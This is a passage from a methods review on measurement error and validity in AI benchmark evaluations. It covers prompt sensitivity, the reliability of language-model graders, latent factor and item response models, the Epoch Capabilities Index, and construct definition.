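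Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in the open-weight models' results, and over a quarter of the commercial models', to changes in the prompt. Widening an interval in proportion would be a mistake, because these figures are for single answers, and much of that variation averages out over a benchmark's items. The figures also include random variation between runs, because each model answered each version only once.

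Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and ignores what it writes. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful rule-based checker for mathematics answers gave similarly stable scores, so a language model isn't essential for this.

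Individual answers still changed. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. The changes largely canceled out in the average. For ordinary rewordings and a sound answer checker, a standard deviation of about 1 point seems a reasonable guess, so the 1-point column of the coverage table is the more typical one. But GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing, so the pilot is still worth running.

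### The ceiling with a single grader

Graders are a bigger problem on open-ended tasks, and an evaluator with only one grader can't measure that grader's error with a reliability coefficient. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The grader got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it couldn't be used to detect the grader's mistakes. Zhu concludes that evaluators need either correct verdicts for comparison or some variation in the grader or its prompt.

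Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, varied the grader on a large scale, collecting 350,000 judgments. The object of measurement was the system, meaning a model with a particular prompt setup, and most of the tests compared 42 of them. Nine language models graded each system's answers from 0 to 5, three times each. For a comparison between systems, a grader's general strictness cancels out, because it affects them all alike. The error that remains is

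σ²_error = σ²_system×item/N + σ²_system×grader/M + σ²_system×item×grader/(NM) + σ²_run/(NMR)

and reliability is σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_error). With one grader and an unlimited number of items, every error term vanishes except the second, and reliability can get no higher than

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×grader)

This is standard algebra from generalizability theory. Anand's contribution was to measure the ceiling for questions from three well-known chat benchmarks and for a fourth set of questions, chosen because systems' answers to them had received very different grades. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable reliability.

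| Source of questions | Ceiling, six current graders | Ceiling, all nine graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 items (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 / 2 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 / 2 |

The nine graders include an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, so the column for the six current graders better reflects current practice. By those figures, a single good grader is adequate for some sets of questions but falls just short for MT-Bench, even if more questions are added. The ceiling depends so much on the panel that a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator states which graders it covers.

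The grading instructions also affect the ceiling. On matched data, using MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. The ceiling rose more, to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), when graders chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one. That test covered only 11 systems and four graders, but even the low end of the interval is above the ceiling for every set scored by marks. Anand therefore attributes the low ceilings to absolute marking, not to language-model graders in general.

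In pairwise grading, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This bias is larger than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Evaluators can cancel it by grading each pair in both orders.

The same variances can be used to calculate the smallest difference between two systems that counts as significant, 1.96 × √(2σ²_error). With absolute marks, 30 items, one grader and one run, this difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. Resampling only the items, as a careful evaluator might do today, gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

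Published improvements are often smaller than these thresholds. The median of the 60 improvements that Anand could convert to the same scale was 0.28 points. Most came from other benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. The comparison is closer for 17 improvements on MT-Bench, all of which fell below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54 points at the full 80 questions. That threshold is somewhat strict because it uses all nine graders and generic instructions, though using MT-Bench's own template lowered the 30-item threshold only from 0.61 to 0.56. Some of those improvements may be real, but a single grader could not have shown that they were.

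Readers usually lack the information to check. Anand retrieved 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 and found 227 that used a language-model grader to compare systems. Only 19.8% of those stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and 45.8% reported uncertainty of any kind. A language model extracted these details, and a human who independently coded 30 of the papers agreed with it 88% of the time.

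Using human graders would not remove the limit. Anand compared how much graders disagreed about particular systems with how much the systems really differed, on article summaries graded by both human experts and language models. The ratio of disagreement to real difference was 0.34 for the human experts and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the language models.

People seem to grade more consistently than models when instructions are reworded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five grading models, including GPT-4o, five equivalent wordings of each grading task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between repeated runs with the same wording was 0.89. Across wordings, each model's average agreement was between about 0.33 and 0.47, compared with 0.80 for human annotators given the same rewordings. Checking an answer against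 supporting evidence was much more stable than rating its general quality. These figures describe agreement on single answers, so they are compatible with Messing's finding that wording barely changed the average safety score.

### Noise between training checkpoints

Developers often score a model several times during training, which adds another source of variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on the same ARC-Challenge questions varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions, or checkpoints. They also trained 20 such models that differed only in their random starting point or the order of the training data. Benchmarks that were noisy across these models were also noisy across checkpoints, so a developer can estimate this error from one training run.

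They wanted to know whether small models can show which training data will be best for a larger one. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often small models put pairs of datasets in the same order as the larger models did. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted this agreement well. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised agreement on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only 16 of MMLU's subject tests, chosen for their high ratios, gave agreement 2.6 points higher than using the whole benchmark, so here too, more items did not give a better result.

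Whether an interval should include this noise depends on the claim. A released model's weights are fixed, so its users have no reason to care how an earlier checkpoint would have scored. But a developer's claim that one training dataset is better than another is about training runs in general, so its interval should include the noise.

### Errors that every grader shares

Averaging over prompts and graders removes only the errors on which they differ. Kishore deliberately made all the language-model graders in the artificial data favor longer answers. The combined grades passed every conventional check, including a correlation of 0.88 with human graders. The bias raised the generalizability coefficient, because the analysis counted the extra marks for length as real differences between the answers. Only a direct test for the effect of length revealed the bias.

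Anand found a similar gap on the article summaries. Using nine graders and 50 articles instead of one grader and 10 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with expert opinion rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Messing says that total evaluation error cannot show whether the items cover the construct. A toxicity benchmark with no examples of coded hate speech would produce estimates that are precise but incomplete, however many prompts and graders the evaluator used. Messing treats coverage as a question of validity that falls outside the framework and needs external evidence.

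A crossed pilot would also fail to detect the invented model's 3-point advantage from training on similar problems. The model would keep that advantage under every reasonable prompt and with every grader, so the pilot's estimate of its capability would include those 3 points.

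## The view that capability is a hidden quantity to be estimated from many benchmarks

Results from other benchmarks could expose such an advantage. If the invented model does 3 points better on these problems than its scores on a dozen other mathematics benchmarks would predict, the extra 3 points probably have more to do with this benchmark than with mathematics. On this view, analysts should estimate capability from many benchmarks at once, with an interval wide enough to cover the benchmark-specific deviation.

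### The latent factor model

Psychologists infer hidden traits from the way test scores rise and fall together. Kearns gives the simplest version of the statistical model they use:

x = Lf + e

x lists one AI model's scores on several benchmarks, and f lists its hidden abilities, called latent factors. L is a table of loadings, which state how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained.

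Suppose there are three benchmarks and two factors, mathematics and factual knowledge, all measured in standard deviations from the average AI model. One model is 1 standard deviation above average in mathematics and 0.5 below average in knowledge, so its factor scores are f = (1, −0.5).

| Benchmark | Loading on mathematics | Loading on knowledge | Predicted score, Lf | Actual score, x | Error, e |
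|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | +0.40 |
| Research problems | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| History quiz | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The prediction for the research problems, for example, is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.65.

Analysts see only the actual scores, but with scores from many AI models they can estimate the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. If the factors are uncorrelated and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. The two mathematics benchmarks should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.56, while the competition problems and the history quiz should correlate at only 0.08. Campbell and Fiske called this pattern convergent and discriminant validity.

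In this example, mathematical ability explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in scores on the competition problems. The other 36% combines benchmark-specific deviation, item-sampling error and run-to-run error. Analysts can estimate the last two using the methods of the first view and subtract them, which leaves the deviation. With only the competition score, the 95% interval for a model's mathematical ability would be about plus or minus 1.2 standard deviations. More benchmarks would narrow it if their errors are unrelated. If two benchmarks share a feature that suits some models, such as an answer format, the estimate of ability will include the effect of that feature.

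### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, replaces the straight lines of the factor model with an S-shaped curve and usually works with single questions. In the version that Kearns describes, the chance of a correct answer is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α is its discrimination and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Take a multiple-choice question with four options, so that c is 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly. If α is 1, moving from one unit below that level to one unit above it raises the chance from 45% to 80%. If α is 3, the same move raises it from 29% to 96%, so the second question is much better at telling the two abilities apart.

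The regression that Keller and colleagues used for NIST is a simple case of this, with no guessing and the same discrimination for every question. When discrimination varies, two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating question counts for more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses the pattern of answers to audit models, since a model that fails easy questions and passes much harder ones is behaving unexpectedly even if its total score looks ordinary.

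The method can also reduce the number of questions a benchmark needs. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses each question to suit the model's estimated ability, and on the knowledge test MMLU it achieved higher validity and lower variance with fifty times fewer questions. Converting scores into ability estimates raised validity, judged against results on other benchmarks, while choosing the questions adaptively reduced variance.

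### From an error in the score to an error in capability

The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. A small error in a score near the top therefore corresponds to a large error in capability:

error in capability ≈ error in score / slope of the curve

If guessing does not raise scores, the slope at a score p is αp(1 − p). The slope is largest at 50% and less than a fifth as large at 95%.

A toy model built on the public code for the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of the size of the effect. On this index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a new model takes the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath:

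| Score | Estimated capability | Score gained per index point | Uncertainty in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | 5.1 points | ±0.75 |
| 95% | 176 | 1.0 point | ±4 |

Both rows are based on the same scatter of about 3.8 percentage points between actual scores and the curve. Dividing this scatter by the slope gives roughly 0.75 index points for the first row and 4 for the second.

The toy model exaggerates the contrast, because real scores scatter less near the ceiling. If item-sampling error were the only source of scatter, the error in capability would be

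√(p(1 − p)/n) / (αp(1 − p)) = 1 / (α√(np(1 − p)))

which is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, instead of more than five times. But the ordinary interval around the score moves in the opposite direction. On a 500-question benchmark, its margin of error shrinks from 4.4 points at a score of 50% to 1.9 points at 95%. A reader who looks only at that interval will think that the nearly saturated benchmark is the more precise one, although it says less about how capable the model is.

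The problem already affects the strongest models. Anthropic computes its own version of the index from about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, in notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, most of those benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made the estimate of its capability less certain.

### The search for a general factor

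Kearns reviews three earlier attempts to find the factors behind benchmark scores. In one, from 2023, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 language models on the tasks in HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. They found three factors, which they named language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension, the largest, explained only 33% of the variance that the tasks shared, but it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models.

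In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the categories from a theory of human cognitive abilities to the test scores of 591 open models, but could not get an acceptable fit. A simpler structure did fit, in which one factor influenced every test and explained 65.6% of the variance in scores. They called this factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research.

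Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues summarized seven benchmark scores for 77 models with principal component analysis. The first component explained about 80% of the variance and helped them predict results on new tasks, which was their goal. However, principal component analysis amounts to setting e to zero in the factor equation. It treats every quirk of a benchmark as part of a capability, so it cannot estimate the benchmark-specific deviation.

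### Is the general factor only model size?

Language models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, do better on almost everything, and human test-takers have no equivalent of parameter count. Kearns suspected that the large general factors reflected model size, and tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 groups of reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

A conventional factor model produced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. It had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks, and size explained 47% of its variation. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences each capability and the capabilities influence the scores:

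capability = w × log(size) + remainder

It also replaced the straight lines with S-shaped curves by converting the scores to log-odds. Two factors of similar size then took the place of the dominant one. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory, a proxy for scale.

The comparison with a third version makes that conclusion doubtful:

| Statistical model | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA (lower is better) |
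|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, without size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped curves, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| S-shaped curves, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Changing the shape of the curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. When Kearns then added size, the shares barely changed. Adding size slightly worsened RMSEA, which measures how badly the statistical model reproduces the observed correlations. But it improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743.

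Models' tendency to do well or badly on everything also remained after a direct correction for size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the eigenvalue of the largest dimension in the data fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19. Size accounts for some of the common factor, but apparently not most of it. A factor that correlates with size could still be a capability, since larger models may be more capable.

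In a second experiment, Kearns predicted models' scores on each of the 19 tasks from capabilities estimated on the other 18. Kearns used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the missing task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on the log-odds scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method, and 3.561 for model size alone.

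The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference comes from a single task, which involves working out when events could have happened. Without that task, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. The published test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same tasks, but its result is also not significant (p ≈ 0.18). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. Both methods did better than size alone on every task, which is probably the most useful result of the experiment because it means the estimated capabilities contain information about new tasks that the number of parameters does not.

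### How much of the variation belongs to one benchmark?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the benchmark-specific deviation. They used the same leaderboard as Kearns, with more than 4,000 open models, but included all six of its benchmarks. These cover instruction following (IFEval), difficult mathematics (MATH Level 5), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two kinds of reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR).

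They first compared six possible structures, repeatedly drawing small sets of questions and fitting each structure to every set. They settled on a bifactor model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are

a₀g + a₁s − b

where g is the AI model's general ability, s is its separate ability on that particular benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ are the question's discriminations for the two abilities. One more flexible structure reproduced the correlations better but predicted held-out answers much worse.

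In a separate analysis, they divided the variance in benchmark scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, the account that submitted it, the way it had been tuned, and the interactions between these. Adding up their components gives this breakdown:

| Source | Share of variance | Share without difficulty | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difficulty of the benchmark | 43.1% | n/a | 12.2 |
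| Differences between groups of models that hold across benchmarks | 27.2% | 48% | 9.7 |
| Differences between groups of models that depend on the benchmark | 14.8% | 26% | 7.2 |
| Remainder | 15.0% | 26% | 7.2 |

Difficulty cancels out when two models are compared on the same benchmark, so the third column is more relevant. The remainder mixes item-sampling and run-to-run error with differences between models that share the same architecture, submitter and tuning, and only some of those differences are specific to one benchmark. The benchmark-specific component is therefore between a quarter and a half of the variance left after removing difficulty. Its standard deviation is at least 7 points, about four times the standard error of the invented model's score on 500 problems.

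Adding those 7 points to every interval would be a mistake, because the six benchmarks measure different things and some of the variation is real ability that only one of them captures. Models that use a chat template had much higher benchmark-specific scores on IFEval, presumably because developers had trained them to follow instructions. That skill is a distraction when estimating general ability, but it may be what matters most to someone choosing an assistant. A collection of mathematics benchmarks would probably show smaller deviations from a common mathematics factor. The leaderboard also stopped taking submissions in March 2025 and contains only open models, many of them small variations on one another.

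Most of the six benchmarks provide little reliable information about a separate ability once the general factor is removed. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85, while the specific factors had reliabilities of 0.68 for IFEval, 0.62 for MATH Level 5, and only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four. These figures come from small samples of questions, so reliability would be higher on the full benchmarks. Even so, a GPQA score seems to reflect mostly general ability and noise.

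Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of average score. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% kept its place. Part of this reshuffling occurs because the method adjusts each estimate for the model's size, tuning and submitter. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better for a user who wants the best model available, since that user doesn't care whether a model's quality comes from its architecture or from whoever tuned it.

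### Safety benchmarks and what they load on

Factor models can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. *BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, analyzes 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of which test general reasoning and ten safety. Without information about which benchmarks were which, the program recovered two main dimensions, one for reasoning and one for safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

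Most benchmarks matched the expected dimension, but BBQ did not. It tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark. Its scores, however, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it by losing track of who is who. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, was also tied more closely to reasoning, but better reasoners got lower scores because failing to provide the knowledge counts as the desired response.

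Averages can also hide differences within a benchmark. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Results on most of its questions followed the safety dimension, but results on its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", followed it much less closely. A model's HarmBench score therefore depends partly on how it responds to requests for copyrighted text.

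Two dimensions may be too few. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzed HarmBench results for the models in HELM Safety, another public collection, and rejected a single factor even within that one benchmark. Its statistical tests supported additional dimensions but didn't show what they represented. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers agreement between safety benchmarks a poor test of their validity, because they target different harms rather than one underlying competence. Both papers are compatible with Ai2's result, since a broad tendency to refuse harmful requests can coexist with many smaller differences. But the broad safety factor could mislead a user worried about one particular harm.

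### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known application of this view is the index in the toy model above. It grew out of the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI controls the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the calculation and 264 AI models with published values.

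The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how steep the curve is. The calculation estimates all of these together, using models that have taken several benchmarks to link the benchmarks to one another. The data in Epoch AI's *interpreting eci* show why this is useful. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of mock AIME problems and 19% on FrontierMath, and a single capability value of about 142 summarizes both, because the second benchmark is much harder. GPT-5 nano, at about 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

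Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses Bayesian modeling for the intervals. This gives a probability distribution over the possible values of C_m, given all the scores, and an interval is the range that contains a chosen share of that distribution, such as 95%. The interval is wider for a model with few results, or with results close to 0% or 100%, where the curves are flat. Unlike an interval computed from a single benchmark, it can allow for benchmark-specific deviations, because they are part of the reason actual scores scatter around the curves.

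Epoch AI publishes a value only for models with at least four benchmark results. Its indices for particular fields, such as mathematics, also require scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general value of 160. When the index first appeared, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. By that standard, the toy model's uncertainty of 4 points is substantial.

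Other ways of summarizing benchmarks give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 over 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far the models in academic papers trail the best available, replaced the index with two alternative scales, and two of its findings kept the same direction. Agreement over such a wide range of models is a fairly easy test to pass. In the first study's data, the best available model improved by more than one standard deviation a year, so any two measures on which newer models do better would correlate strongly.

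### Different models, different factors

The size of a general factor depends on which AI models the analysts include. Suppose that general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and the benchmark-specific deviation has a standard deviation of 7, which is roughly what Hardy and colleagues found. Two benchmarks would then correlate at

10² / (10² + 7²) = 0.67

If the analysts kept only the leading models, and general ability varied among those by just 3 points, the correlation would be 3² / (3² + 7²) = 0.16. The general factor would nearly vanish, even though the benchmarks and the deviations were the same. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones is almost certain to produce a strong general factor, but that factor may not help in choosing between two frontier models, because the benchmark-specific deviations may well be larger than the difference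 in capability.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Ten coding benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark will produce a "general" factor that mostly measures coding ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

As a check, Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks and fitted the bifactor model again. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is conventionally good, the fit fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. Flexible factor models can fit reasonably well even when the groups they describe are meaningless, so good fit is weak evidence that the factors are real abilities. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. Hardy and colleagues caution that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors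 in human data, and that nobody has established whether they do the same for language models.

### What a factor stands for

Researchers name the factors, and more than one set of factors can fit the same scores. In the three-benchmark example, the AI model had a mathematics value of 1 and a knowledge value of −0.5. An analyst could instead describe it by its overall level, (1 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.35, and its leaning toward mathematics over knowledge, (1 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.06. Converting the loadings to match gives the competition problems a loading of 0.57 on each new factor, and their predicted score is still 0.80. The other two predictions don't change either. No amount of data from these benchmarks could show whether the real abilities are mathematics and knowledge, or a general ability and a leaning. Software picks one description by a rule, such as preferring tables with many loadings near zero.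 This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions about the fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns's largest factor.

A factor can also reflect something other than ability, because it captures whatever makes scores rise together. Developers can raise many scores at once by training heavily on the style of popular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate models whose developers optimize for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

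If the invented model's 3-point advantage is confined to one benchmark, its results on the others will pull the estimate back toward its true capability of 74. But if its developer had prepared it equally well for every popular mathematics benchmark, it would gain 3 points on all of them, and the estimate would settle near 77. Adding more such benchmarks would only narrow the interval around 77.

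## The view that no interval helps until the capability is defined

Whether 74 or 77 is the right figure for the invented model depends on what "capability" means. In the example, it meant the model's average score over many well-made mathematics benchmarks of ordinary difficulty. Two people who disagree about which benchmarks belong in that average will disagree about the model's capability even if they know every score. On this view, they have to agree on the benchmarks before anyone computes an interval, because an interval is an estimate of a specific quantity, and words such as "reasoning" and "safety" often don't specify one.

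Suppose the model also attempts 500 proof-writing problems and gets 40% of them right. One evaluator takes mathematical ability to be half problem solving and half proof, and reports 60% plus or minus 2.8 points. Another gives proof a quarter of the weight and reports 70% plus or minus 2.8 points. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Their intervals don't overlap, and more problems would narrow both intervals but leave the scores 10 points apart.

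These definitions aren't interchangeable in the way that reasonable prompts for the same question are. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the definition as one more facet, like prompts and graders, and widen the interval to cover both figures. A reader who needs proofs written needs the 40% figure, and an average over definitions would hide it.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to a missing definition. In the measurement theory they borrow from the social sciences, a researcher turns a loose background concept into one explicit definition before building an instrument. They observe that machine learning researchers appear to go straight from the concept to the instrument.

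### Benchmarks presented as general

Raji, Bender and colleagues made this complaint before today's chatbots, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They compared broad benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly shows everything in the world, with one room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall. A finite and rather arbitrary collection can't represent everything, even if more rooms are added.

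Their two main cases were GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and narrowed the list partly on practical grounds such as licensing. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. About 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. In 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called an above-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

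This is a problem for any interval that treats the items as a sample. A population of sentence pairs like those in GLUE is easy to imagine, but there is no list of "language understanding" tasks from which GLUE's creators could have drawn at random. Resampling whole tasks would give a wider interval, but it would describe only the tasks that this group of colleagues might have proposed.

A narrow interval can guarantee little, as ImageNet shows. Its test set is large enough that resampling the images barely changes a model's score. But Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. If "image recognition" covers both sets, the narrow interval around the original score did not capture the uncertainty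 about a model's image recognition.

Raji and colleagues want to use benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and methods such as error analysis and systematically built test suites for broader questions. Their argument against the word "general" seems strong, but it is weaker against broad benchmarks altogether, and they don't deny that these are useful. They accept, for instance, that GLUE can show whether a model does well across the benchmark's own tasks.

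### A review of 445 benchmarks

The best evidence on how common the problem is comes from Bean and colleagues, who began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. In a check on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers and accepted 445.

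The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it measured, how it chose and scored its items, and what it claimed. Most papers had one main reviewer, but two people independently coded a random 46. On average they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. The review also reports a kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of possible answers. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than random guessers would, and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.52, but some of the questions that matter most here did much worse:

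| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| The paper compares its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| The claims fit the scope of the definition | 96% | 92.7% | 0.85 |

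The 78.2% in the top row is close to useless, because two reviewers agreed on that row barely more often than they would have by chance. Another team could plausibly have reported a very different figure. The disagreement may still support the fourth view, because a definition that one expert can see and another can't doesn't help readers much. But it could also mean that the reviewers understood the question differently.

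The bottom row is the most reliable, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The reviewers thought the claims in nearly every paper were consistent with the definition in use. If they were right, much of the overreach must happen later, when developers and journalists quote the score without the definition. A claim can also fit a definition more easily when the definition is vague.

Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The standard interval also assumes a random sample of items, but only 7.0% of the papers relied on random sampling alone, and another 10.1% combined it with other methods. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also leaves out everything since 2024.

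Several of the review's eight recommendations concern error. Benchmark authors should justify the number of items by its statistical power and report uncertainty for every main score. They should say what their definition of the construct leaves out and measure the construct's parts separately. If the task also requires an unrelated skill, such as producing a strict output format, they should test that skill alone and adjust for it. They should also examine wrong answers to see whether models failed for reasons unrelated to the construct.

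Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Its creators attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so the reviewers suggest marking how much of each skill every problem demands. Arithmetic slips are another source of error, which a benchmark could remove by accepting an unevaluated expression as the answer. The reviewers judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though scores have probably risen over time partly because models saw the questions in training. They also note the lack of an error analysis and ask for greater clarity when people read the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

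### Three accounts of validity

Telling authors to define the construct doesn't tell them what counts as an adequate definition. Psychologists and philosophers have three main answers, which ask different things of someone who has built a "reasoning" benchmark:

| Account | When a score is valid | What the benchmark's author must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to other measures as a theory of the construct predicts | A theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, and correlations that fit it |
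| Argument (Messick, Kane) | Evidence supports each step from the score to its interpretation or use | A stated claim, the assumptions behind it, and evidence for each assumption |
| Causal (Borsboom) | The construct exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Evidence of something inside the model that is reasoning and produces the answers |

Cronbach and Meehl called their web of relations a nomological network. "Nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful", as Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a word such as "anxiety" gets its meaning from its place in the network. When two tests of one construct fail to correlate, either test or the theory could be wrong, and the correlation alone can't show which.

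The argument account, which Michael Kane developed from Messick's work, starts from the claim a researcher wants to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks by breaking the claim into smaller inferences. For the invented model, these might run from a score of 80% on 500 problems to performance on similar problems, then to other mathematics benchmarks, then to mathematics, and finally to a decision to let it file someone's taxes. The last step also requires, among other things, that the decision rule be fair to different groups and have no harmful side effects. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion fails if any one of them does. The ordinary interval covers only the first step. If the evidence for a later step is weak, the researcher has to narrow the claim.

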